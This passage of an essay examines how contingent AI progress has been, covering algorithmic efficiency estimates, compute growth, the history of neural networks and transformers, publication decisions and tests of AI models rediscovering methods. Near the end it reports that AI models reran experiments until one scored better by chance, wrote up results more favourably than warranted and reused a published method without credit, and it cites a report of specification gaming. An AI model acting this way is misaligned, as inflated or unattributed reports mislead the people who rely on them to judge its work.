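The averaging argument also works only if progress comes from many contributions of similar size. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether this is true of algorithmic progress. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

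In the first set of experiments, researchers replaced one component at a time in a small modern transformer with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. Together with the move to the transformer, the changes made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including estimates from other research for untested changes still left the total gain below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

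Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A transformer without its newer components improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one. The LSTM improved more slowly, so the transformer's advantage widened as compute increased, from about 8-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one.

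The scaling law explains why. Suppose the older design has exponent a and the newer one has exponent b. Let f(C) be the factor by which the newer design cuts the compute needed to match an older model trained with compute C. Setting the two avoidable losses equal gives

f(C) = k·C^(1 − a/b)

where k is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the newer design always saves the same proportion of compute. If b is larger than a, the saving grows with every increase in C, even if nobody invents anything else.

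By extending these curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 calculations, the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the researchers accounted for a gain of 3,360-fold:

| Source of gain | Efficiency gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's training recipe to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. Two changes make up 88% of the total, and both are worth more at larger scales.

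A single discovery can produce steady measured progress if its advantage grows with computing power. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, as compute follows its historical trend, the measured advantage of a recent type of transformer over the LSTM grows by 63% a year. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so their yearly progress is zero. The apparently steady flow of discoveries may largely be one old discovery becoming more valuable as companies buy more chips.

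If that is right, cancelling the project that produced the transformer could have delayed progress by years. An LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 calculations would have performed only as well as a transformer trained with 1/352 as much compute. On the trend the researchers used, compute takes about four years to grow that much. The delay would have been shorter if someone had soon invented the transformer anyway or found another design that scaled as well.

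These numbers depend on a very long extrapolation. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 calculations, but the researchers apply the result to models more than 100,000 times larger. A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the answer a lot. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues had found negligible changes in the exponents, but they compared published models rather than running experiments. Ho now gives the newer result considerable weight but doesn't regard it as decisive.

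The test may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers took years to find the best way to scale transformers, and that similar effort might improve the LSTM's results. They found very little earlier research on scaling LSTMs.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation, which is that researchers developed methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With smaller budgets, they might have focused on methods that work well in small models. Losing the transformer would then have mattered less than the 352-fold figure suggests, although AI would have taken a different form.

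### Who decides how much compute there is

Sutton attributed the growth in computation to its falling cost. That was a good reason to treat the growth as inevitable, since chip prices depend on a large industry with many customers. But falling prices explain only a small part of recent growth. If computing power per dollar grows 1.49× a year, a fixed budget buys about 11 times as much after six years, whereas the training compute of leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Most of the difference came from larger budgets.

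Training compute that grows 5× a year rises 25-fold in two years. With a fixed budget and chips improving at the recent rate, the same increase would take eight years. It would probably take longer, because chipmakers would have had less reason to improve AI chips if customers had bought fewer.

Companies base these budgets on what they believe about the future. A very large data centre takes about two years to build, so a company has to commit the money before it knows how good the resulting models will be. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The scaling laws are a reason to commit such sums, since they predict how much extra compute will improve a model. If researchers had published them three years later, investors might have delayed their spending too.

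A determinist could reply that if large models are worth the money, somebody will pay for them. This is convincing for the mid-2020s, when several companies were earning billions from AI and a cautious one would have lost customers to its rivals. It is much less convincing for 2020, when few people were willing to risk large sums on a language model. Growth in compute therefore looks path-dependent. Early spending produced results, the results attracted more money, and after a certain point no single investor's doubts could stop the growth.

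Computing power may also not continue to grow at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018, and that runs will reach the longest sensible length, about nine months, by around 2027. The leading companies have also increased their computing power partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI expects this could end within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world makes.

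### When the chips for GPT-4 existed

Barnett and colleagues use hardware to argue that AI arrived about as soon as it could have. They say Nvidia's revenue implies that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so the delay was only two years. They don't show how they estimated computing power from revenue, but the date may well be about right.

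Even so, 2020 isn't a firm date, because the compute needed for a model as good as GPT-4 depends on the methods used. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed to a third each year, a developer using the methods of 2020 would have needed nine times as much as OpenAI used in 2022. Better methods would have made an earlier date possible. Nvidia's sales aren't an independent limit either, because the company makes more chips when demand rises. And "available" here seems to mean that the chips existed somewhere in the world, but a developer would have had to gather them in one project.

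The argument also has a more serious problem, which is that it works in only one direction. We can use the supply of chips to estimate the earliest that GPT-4 could have come, which is not much before 2020, but not to show that it had to come soon afterwards. If GPT-4 was on Epoch AI's fivefold annual trend, the largest language models of 2020 used only about a twenty-fifth of the compute that it used two years later. The rest of the chips were already in use for other work, and would have stayed in use for it until somebody decided that a much larger neural network was a better use for them.

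## Whether the turn to neural networks was a matter of chance

In 2008 hardly any AI researcher would have chosen neural networks. A neural network is a web of simple units that learns as a training program adjusts the strength, or weight, of the connections between them. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts taking a computer science course at Princeton that autumn and coming away thinking that neural networks had become a backwater. Five years later they were taking over the field. The turn to neural networks is the largest change of direction AI has had, so it is a good test of whether chance can decide what the field gets locked into.

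### *Perceptrons*

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the best-known early neural network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book proving that a network with only one layer of adjustable weights can't learn some very simple patterns. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of them 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. It answers yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, so it needs

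w₁ > t, w₂ > t, 0 ≤ t and w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

The first two conditions make w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, so the sum is also greater than t, which contradicts the last condition. A second layer removes the problem, but at the time nobody had a good way to train one. Minsky and Papert guessed, but did not prove, that larger networks would disappoint as well.

In the popular account, the book stopped neural network research for more than a decade. Minsky encouraged this view in 1981, telling an interviewer that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and "our book put a stop to those". Papert was more sceptical. His *One AI or Many?*, on the site Daily Papert, compares the standard history to a fairy tale.

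Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) and found that the field was in trouble before Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* came out. Groups at Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute had already given up on neural networks. The Pentagon's research agency had chosen symbolic AI, in which programmers write rules for manipulating symbols. Rosenblatt carried on, but Congress now wanted military research to have direct military relevance, and his grants ended. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

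The book therefore probably made less difference than it does in the popular version of the story. Without it, neural network researchers would still have lacked money and a training method. It may have prolonged the slump, since Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks at MIT in those years, complained of its authors' hostility. Olazaran attributes the outcome to the winners' allies and rhetoric, but he assumes that technical superiority can't explain how a scientific controversy ends, so we can't learn from his history whether the networks of 1970 would have worked with continued funding.

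### A method with many inventors

The missing training method was backpropagation. To improve a network, a program has to calculate how much each weight contributes to the error. Changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take a million runs for a million weights. Backpropagation starts with the error at the output and applies the chain rule from calculus layer by layer towards the input, which gives every weight's contribution in a single backward pass.

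Nobody was indispensable to this invention. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) and *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a history by the neural network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, list most of the people in this table:

| Date | Inventor | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Arthur Bryson and other control theorists | Used an early form of the method |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | Described it in a master's thesis that didn't mention neural networks |
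| 1974 | Paul Werbos | Used it for political forecasting in a doctoral thesis |
| 1981 | Paul Werbos | Applied it to neural networks |
| 1985 | David Parker; Yann LeCun | Each developed a similar method independently |
| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | Published the version that caught on |

Hinton later confirmed that many people had invented it before 1986, according to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022).

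Several people discovered backpropagation independently, so its invention was nearly certain, but it still took at least twelve years after Werbos's thesis to catch on. Werbos told Olazaran that he had taken the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 as a way around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky was not interested. Minsky also remembered the idea, but thought it trivial and said that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow for it. Werbos's thesis committee at Harvard would not give him a doctorate for applying it to neural networks, so he wrote his thesis about politics.

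If Minsky had been enthusiastic about neural networks, small ones might have arrived ten or fifteen years earlier. In an online discussion of *the perceptron controversy*, one commenter estimates that training TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon network of the 1990s, took about 2 × 10^13 calculations. He thinks 1960s hardware could have updated 10,000 weights 10,000 times a second, which would have finished the training in a little over two days. A computer engineer replies that such a machine would have been very expensive and that small networks had few practical uses. Both may be right, but the network that changed the field in 2012 had 60 million weights, 6,000 times as many as the imagined machine, and enthusiasm in 1971 could not have made a network that size affordable.

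Neural networks had a second slump after their revival in the late 1980s. They were good at reading handwritten digits, and the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM) that banks used LeCun's system to process cheques from 1996. They did badly with larger images. By the early 2000s most researchers preferred support vector machines, which have a firmer mathematical basis and are much easier to train. A few groups kept working on neural networks, led by Hinton in Toronto, LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Schmidhuber in Lugano. The approach could have survived the loss of any one of these groups, which were spread across three countries.

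### CUDA, ImageNet and AlexNet

The hardware that ended this slump came from video games. A graphics processing unit (GPU) contains many small processors that draw different parts of the screen at once. In 2006 the chipmaker Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that lets programmers use GPUs for other calculations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped scientists would use it for things like weather simulation, and wasn't thinking about neural networks. Investors disliked the project, and Nvidia's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008. A more cautious chief executive might well have dropped CUDA.

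The data came from Fei-Fei Li, who in 2007 began to build ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. She and her student calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label them. Li then heard about Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service for hiring people online to do small tasks, and used it to finish in two years. The collection had 14 million images, but when she presented it in 2009, the conference accepted it only as a poster. To attract attention, she started an annual contest in 2010 with 1.4 million of the images.

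Each program in the contest had five guesses at what an image showed, and made an error if all five were wrong. The best program of 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and the best of 2011 had about 26%. Both were support vector machines. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network, AlexNet, which had an error rate of 16.4%. Every other team that year had an error rate of 25% or more, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*.

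AlexNet's design was close to that of LeCun's networks from the 1990s. The main difference was that AlexNet had a thousand times as many weights as LeCun's 1998 network, which had 60,000. Krizhevsky and Sutskever trained it on two Nvidia gaming cards. LeCun could not have trained a network that large in the early 1990s, because no chip was fast enough and nobody had collected enough images. Nobody could have shown then what large neural networks would do, though neural networks may have deserved more attention in those years.

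### If AlexNet had never entered

If Krizhevsky had never built AlexNet and nothing else had changed, other methods would have reached its error rate in about 2015, going by the improvement between 2010 and 2011. But a trend based on two contests is very weak evidence, and the nearest competition came from other neural networks.

A group in Lugano had already used GPU-trained networks to win a contest in recognising traffic signs in 2011. In February 2012, eight months before Krizhevsky presented AlexNet's results, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported nearly human accuracy on handwritten digits and half the human error rate on traffic signs. In speech recognition, Hinton and two students had taken only months in 2009 to match a system that Microsoft had worked on for over a decade. The speech work would have happened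 without AlexNet, but it depended on Hinton.

Li's images and Nvidia's cards were available to everyone, and the contest took place every year, so somebody would probably have won it with a neural network in 2013 or 2014. Image recognition would then have been delayed by one or two years, and speech recognition by less. The delay could have been longer, because the Lugano group's successes were on easier problems with far fewer categories, and no other team had tried a deep neural network in Li's contest. But a delay of a decade seems implausible.

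If the Lugano group had produced the famous result instead, the effect on who controlled AI development would have been larger, because different people would have had the first choice of jobs and money. Within months of the contest, Google paid $44 million for a company consisting of Hinton and his two students. One of the students, Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI.

Losing gaming chips (GPUs) would have mattered much more than losing AlexNet, because both groups depended on the chips. *Multi-Column Deep Neural Networks for Offline Handwritten Chinese Character Classification* (2013) reports that one of the Lugano group's networks ran 14 times as fast on the model of gaming card AlexNet used as on an ordinary four-core processor. If ordinary processors doubled in speed every two years, they would have needed nearly eight years to catch up. A rich company could have avoided the wait by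 buying more processors. Hooker (2020) describes a task that took 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 and two cores and four GPUs a year later. Without GPUs, large neural networks might have started in a few wealthy companies instead of a university.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She thinks poorly suited hardware held neural networks back for decades. Training them consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which ordinary processors did slowly and GPUs happened to do fast.

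Hooker's history is good evidence that unsuitable hardware can delay a method that later succeeds. It is weaker evidence that hardware kept a better method than neural networks from succeeding, and she admits that it is hard to model what would have happened on different chips. Her best candidate for a method that hardware is holding back today is the capsule network, whose operations run poorly on GPUs. But capsule networks are themselves neural networks, so even this example only concerns which kind of neural network succeeds.

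An early advantage from hardware lasts only if it grows as more people use the method. The fit between GPUs and neural networks doesn't grow this way, since a chip doesn't multiply faster when more researchers own one. But software has increasing returns, because when thousands of people train similar networks, some write faster code for the common operations and the rest can use it. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026), on AI models of atoms and molecules, notes that the speed of a single algorithm can vary tenfold with the details of its implementation. An unpopular method may therefore look ten times slower than it needs to be because nobody has tuned it.

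Chip design has increasing returns because its cost is mostly fixed. Hooker says a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. At $30 million, the cost per customer is $30,000 with a thousand customers and $30 with a million. Once neural networks had enough users, chipmakers could afford to design for them. Nvidia added circuits called Tensor Cores for multiplying tables of numbers. This made neural networks cheaper to run and gave researchers another reason to use them.

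*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a paper on AI architectures, describes the same process for the transformer. It argues that the transformer attracted more benchmarks, better tools and more investment because it suited GPUs, until its dominance could look theoretically inevitable even though it was partly a matter of convenience.

Spending more on the same method, by contrast, has diminishing returns. François Chollet, a designer of deep learning software, estimated in an interview that models that cost $100 million to train were perhaps twice as good as those that cost $1 million. Diminishing returns should eventually push AI companies towards neglected alternatives, as in Arthur's model, although companies have since made large gains with reasoning models, which didn't require a new type of network.

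### Shared tests and a single approach

Chollet was speaking to Koch and Peterson, who argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) that benchmarks are to blame for much of the field's uniformity. A benchmark is a shared test that gives each program a score. After the disappointments of the 1980s, American government funders pushed AI researchers towards such tests so they could see whether their money was producing anything. If a paper's value depends on beating the best score, the safest career choice is to improve the leading method slightly. Each improvement then raises the score a rival has to beat, which is another source of increasing returns.

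Koch and Peterson estimated how many papers appeared on each type of method between 1993 and 2018. Work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while work on the other methods stayed flat even as the field grew rapidly. We would expect this if researchers were following the crowd, but also if neural networks were better. Koch and Peterson themselves say that other methods could not make as much use of GPUs or large datasets.

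Their evidence about how researchers measured performance is more convincing. Machine learning papers used to plot accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that learned from little data. Later papers mostly gave a table of final accuracies. Neural networks need a lot of data, so AlexNet's victory would have looked less complete under the older convention. The choice of measure may therefore have affected which form of AI became dominant, at least among researchers who couldn't get large datasets.

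Benchmarks can also break lock-in. In 2012 most computer vision researchers thought neural networks were obsolete, and a single contest result changed their minds. In 1971 Werbos had no such contest to enter and had to persuade a thesis committee.

### What a rival would face now

Some kind of neural network would probably have succeeded once cheap parallel chips and large datasets existed. Several groups were working on them, and support vector machines lost their lead despite a decade of popularity. Chance seems to have had more influence on which kind succeeded, because that kind relies on huge matrix multiplications that suit GPUs, and gamers happened to have paid for GPUs.

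Nvidia's position is strong, but a company with enough money can switch away from its chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that GPUs remain the default even where competing chips match or exceed their specifications, mainly because Nvidia's CUDA software is mature and switching is costly. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that Google trains its models on its own chips, called TPUs, with its own software.

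Switching to a different type of computation is harder, because Google's chips also specialise in multiplying tables of numbers. *Toward a Universal GPU Instruction Set Architecture* (2026) finds that the GPU designs of four independent vendors converged over 15 years. This resembles multiple discovery and suggests there are good engineering reasons for the shared design. The evidence is not conclusive, because the companies could study one another's products and often sold to the same kinds of customer.

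Today's chips constrain people who design alternatives to the transformer. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a network whose parts respond only to their neighbours. Its designers think it would suit a future kind of chip, but they still made sure it could train efficiently on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that a lack of efficient hardware may lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which refines a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing it piece by piece. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) proposes designing algorithms and chips together, so that the computation directly uses the physics of the circuits. These are reasons to think that good alternatives could exist, but not evidence that one would beat the transformer at full scale.

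If a new design needs half as many calculations as a transformer, but its untuned code performs them at a tenth of the speed, it will take five times as long to run. Few people will tune the code until they have seen the design work at a large scale, and few will fund a large-scale test of a design that runs so slowly. A design that is only twice as efficient could therefore easily fail.

The cost of a special chip is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2020. Even $80 million is less than 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. A large company could afford to build one for a design whose advantage grew with scale, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to have done. A growing advantage would eventually outweigh a fixed tenfold handicap. Researchers can look for such an advantage by training small models of several sizes before anyone pays for a chip,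 whereas the buyers in Arthur's second table could not test technology B before choosing A.

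## How much difference one research paper makes

If any single paper changed the course of AI, it was probably *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer. Eight researchers at Google presented the transformer that June as a better way to translate between languages, and most leading language models now use some version of it.

The best translation programs of the time were recurrent networks such as the LSTM. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, so it can't process the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth. During training, a transformer processes all the words at once and relates them to one another through attention:

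Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V

Each word has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are tables of these lists for all the words. The network multiplies a word's query by every word's key to get a score for each pair, then divides the scores by the square root of d, the length of a key. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the word's output is the weighted average of all the values. In "the dog that chased the cats was tired", the word "was" can therefore draw directly on "dog", even though "cats" is nearer.

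### A conversation in a hallway

A footnote to "Attention Is All You Need" credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrence with attention, and Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin with building the first transformers. According to NBC Chicago, Polosukhin went back to his desk after a brainstorming lunch and built what may have been the first one. He left Google the same year. Noam Shazeer recalls in The Batch's *AI Transformed* that he joined the project because he overheard colleagues in the hallway talking about replacing LSTMs with attention.

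Shazeer then proposed three parts of the design, so the paper would have been different if he had taken another route to his desk. But two of the three had close substitutes. The first, the formula above, adds only the division by √d to a kind of attention already in use. The second marks the order of the words, and the team got nearly identical results when it let the network learn the positions instead. The third, multi-head attention, runs several small attention calculations side by side. Using only one lowered the translation score by 0.9 points on a 100-point scale. Without Shazeer, the others might have published a slightly worse transformer, or they might have given up on an idea that at first didn't work well enough.

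### Who else was close

Attention itself was nearly three years old. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added it to a recurrent network in September 2014 (*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*) because they suspected that squeezing a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers was limiting translation quality. A month later, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka used attention to connect a network to an external memory (*Neural Turing Machines*). The interval is so short that the two groups probably developed their methods separately.

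Other researchers were trying to get rid of recurrence. At Facebook, Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2016), in *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation*, used convolution, which combines each word with its neighbours, for the part of the network that reads the original sentence. In May 2017, a month before the transformer, Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, did the same for the part that writes the translation. Their design already had much in common with Google's:

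| | Recurrent network with attention, 2014 | Facebook, May 2017 | Google, June 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes all words at once in training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses attention to link the translation to the original | Yes | Yes, in every layer that writes the translation | Yes |
| Relates words within a sentence through | Recurrence | Convolution | Attention |

The missing step was to use attention within a sentence. Other groups had done this for reading comprehension and summaries, usually alongside a recurrent network. Facebook's team also had a reason to try it, because with convolution the number of steps needed to connect two words grows with the distance between them, a serious problem in long texts. Someone would probably have combined these parts within a year or two.

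### What would have been missing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI models on human feedback, disagree about how much would have changed without the transformer. Yudkowsky expects AI to advance partly in jumps, when somebody finds an idea that works far better than earlier ones. On that view, AI could have been much less advanced without the transformer. Christiano expects smoother progress, because many people work on anything valuable and somebody has usually built a slightly worse version first.

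Christiano agrees that the transformer had a large effect, but he objects that nobody can measure how much progress would have been lost without it just by looking at what happened. That depends on what other researchers would have done instead and how well it would have worked. He also asks what people imagine going differently in a world without transformers, since LSTMs with attention were already popular by 2017. Perhaps nobody ever proposed attention, everyone ignored it after 2014, or people used it for translation without thinking of applying it within a sentence. The first two changes remove far more than one paper, while the third removes only the paper but leaves us to explain why nobody at Facebook or elsewhere took the remaining step.

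The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a case that researchers could have reached the design gradually. *You Could’ve Invented Transformers* starts with programs that predict the next word by counting short phrases, and fixes one weakness at a time:

1. Counting fails for rare phrases, so represent each word by a list of numbers that is similar for similar words.
2. A network that reads a fixed number of words can't use a long context, so slide the same small pattern detector along the text.
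3. Information still takes many layers to cross a long text, so let every word influence every other word directly.
4. The strength of each influence is the same for every text, so let it depend on the words themselves.

The fourth step leads to attention, and Gwern calls it the trickiest. He also says this history is imaginary and that the real inventors relied on a huge amount of trial and error. Two of the designs he uses as stepping stones, the MLP-Mixer and dynamic convolutions, appeared only after the transformer. It is easy to invent a smooth series of steps to a design we already know. But researchers had taken the trickiest step by 2014, by a different route, so its difficulty isn't a reason to think the transformer was hard to reach in 2017.

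Shazeer has suggested that the field could have managed with recurrent networks. NVIDIA quotes him comparing them to the steam engine, on which people "could have done the industrial revolution", though it would have been "a pain". His comparison plays down the importance of the transformer, which he helped invent, and that makes it more credible, but he didn't estimate how much longer progress would have taken with recurrent networks.

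### An upper limit on the delay

We can put a rough limit on the delay without knowing what anyone else would have invented. Suppose a method cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor g, and effective compute from all other sources grows by a factor G each year. Without the method, developers need g times as much. After t years, growth has given them G^t times as much, so they catch up when G^t = g, or

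t = ln g / ln G

If a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of ten and available compute grows fourfold a year, not having the method delays progress by ln 10/ln 4, or about 1.7 years. This is a maximum because it assumes nobody ever finds the method or a substitute.

Most improvements are much smaller. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Anthropic's model Fable found a way to train a small image-recognition network in 1.828 seconds instead of 1.98. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a training method called Muon, which people invented in 2024, cut the time to train a small language model from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. If these savings carried over to large models, their loss would cost weeks or months:

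| Method | Saving (g) | Longest delay if G = 4 | Longest delay if G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable's faster image training | 1.08 | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Muon | 1.26 | 2 months | 6 weeks |
| A tenfold saving | 10 | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| Transformer compared with LSTM | 352 | 4.2 years | 2.8 years |

The last row uses the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, which compares the transformer with the LSTM. That may be the wrong comparison, because developers could have used Facebook's design if Google had never built the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues estimated the training compute of both designs. In English-to-German translation, their smaller transformer scored 27.3 BLEU, while Facebook's network scored 25.2 and used 2.9 times as much compute. In English-to-French translation, their larger transformer scored 41.8, while Facebook's network scored 40.5 and used 6.5 times as much. If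 training compute grows fourfold a year, these differences equal 9 months and 16 months of growth.

Those figures are too low, because the transformers also translated better. Facebook's team came closer to the transformers' scores by combining several networks, which scored 26.4 and 41.3 but used 23 and 52 times as much compute. That gap would mean a delay of two to three years, which is probably too high because combining networks wastes compute. The 2017 translation results therefore suggest a delay of one to three years, even if nobody had thought of the transformer in the meantime. Nobody knows how well Facebook's design would have done at the scale of today's language models.

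The formula can fail in several ways, most importantly because G may depend on the method. Shazeer was surprised that developers could train one large transformer at great expense and then use it cheaply for many kinds of tasks, which gave companies a reason to pay for bigger ones. If yearly growth without the transformer had been twofold instead of fourfold, a tenfold saving would have been equal to 3.3 years of growth rather than 1.7.

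Extra compute also may not make up for not having the method. Most growth in compute comes from using more chips at once, but a recurrent network has to take its steps in order, so a developer with a hundred times as many chips can't simply train it on a hundred times as much text in the same time. Shazeer adds that keeping these chips busy meant processing many examples at once, which filled their memory and limited the size of the model.

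Finally, the saving may grow with scale, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to. Suppose it grows by half each year while compute grows fourfold. To match one more year of transformer progress, developers using the older design would need 4 × 1.5 = 6 times as much compute, which would take about 1.3 years (ln 6/ln 4) to reach. They would fall another three and a half months behind every year until somebody found a better design.

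### Publishing the method

Google could have kept the transformer secret, but it published the paper and released its code. In *Transformer*, from August 2017, Google Research invited everyone to train their own networks with a few commands. Polosukhin still thinks openness was the right decision at the time.

If Google had kept the transformer secret, it would have built its first one just as soon, but everyone else would have had to wait until they invented one themselves. The decision to publish therefore had more effect on who controlled the technology than the discovery did. It probably also affected how quickly the technology advanced, because thousands of people outside Google went on to improve the design.

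Cottier (2022), in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, studied how long such a lead lasts by examining GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, and eight similar models. According to Rethink Priorities, which published the study, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, 7 months after GPT-3, and Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy about as good as GPT-3, after 23 months.

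Copying GPT-3 cost much less than developing it. OpenAI spent an estimated $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, with a 90% range of $15 million to $130 million. Meta spent about $6 million on its copy, with a core team of 11 people to OpenAI's 25. Cottier found that access to compute was still a significant barrier, but that open-source tools and the publicity around GPT-3 helped other developers follow.

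Few of the early followers were trying to make an exact copy. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of the study, finds that until Meta's release most groups got a similar model by adding their own research to what others had published. What they could build on depended on further decisions about publication. DeepMind didn't describe Gopher publicly until December 2021, a year after training it, and the delay probably slowed other groups. But according to *Publication decisions for large language models*, such secrecy was hard to keep up because researchers at leading companies still had a strong incentive to publish details of their models.

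These intervals are weaker evidence of how long rediscovery takes than they seem, because DeepMind had read OpenAI's paper and knew that a very large language model was worth the money. The seven months are better read as a minimum for how much later the result would have come without that paper.

Followers may now catch up faster. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in cybersecurity the best model anyone can download is six to seven months behind the best closed models. That gap isn't directly comparable with Meta's 23 months, because the downloadable model's developers were not trying to copy one particular model.

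### Four months after o1

OpenAI published much less about o1, its first reasoning model, released in September 2024. The approach grew out of work known as Q-Star and later as Strawberry, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. In January 2025 the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI published papers on their reasoning models, R1 and Kimi k1.5, within days of each other.

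Each company had trained a model by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. Neither needed the elaborate search through possible lines of reasoning that many people suspected was behind o1. Two companies found much the same simple method in four months, so it can't have been very hard to find once people were looking for it.

OpenAI had kept o1's full reasoning and its training recipe secret, but it had announced the most useful part, which was that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning and improved with more training and more time to think. DeepSeek and Moonshot probably worked out the details separately, but both had this hint. Their results are therefore weaker evidence of independent discovery than the same results from two groups that had never heard of o1.

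However, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1, and tested it on mathematics, in February 2024, seven months before o1. It might well have reached a reasoning model without OpenAI's example, though perhaps in late 2025 instead of January. Four months is again the minimum, but here the formula gives no useful maximum, because nobody knows how much ordinary training would replace the gains from reasoning, or whether any amount would be enough.

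### Asking AI models to rediscover a method

Epoch AI tested rediscovery by asking two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Both models' training data stopped before the method was published, and neither model had internet access, so they couldn't have taken hints from it. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time.

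The human method comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning on code or mathematics, a model gets only a score for each attempt, which doesn't show where it went wrong. The paper's method also uses written feedback, such as an error message from a failed program, to give the model much more detailed guidance on its attempt.

Neither AI model found anything comparable. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15%. These gains seem to have come from methods it had learned in training. Fable 5's technique didn't help. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

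The two models' failure is weak evidence that the method was hard to rediscover. If each had an even chance of success, both would still fail one time in four. Two AI models are also a poor substitute for a whole field, which has hundreds of groups with different ideas.

The follow-up tests make a low score even harder to interpret. Owen and Bye tried newer models that had probably seen the paper in training, and also gave Fable 5 the text. None of these models matched the original result. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method, without mentioning its source. If a model falls short even after seeing the paper, it may fail without the paper because it executes poorly, not because the idea is hard to come up with.

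Other tests also suggest that a model's performance depends heavily on which part of research it has to do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering in six days but made no substantial progress on the questions. By contrast, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed problem and a separate program to write the code, so they only had to design experiments and interpret the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human expert, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37.

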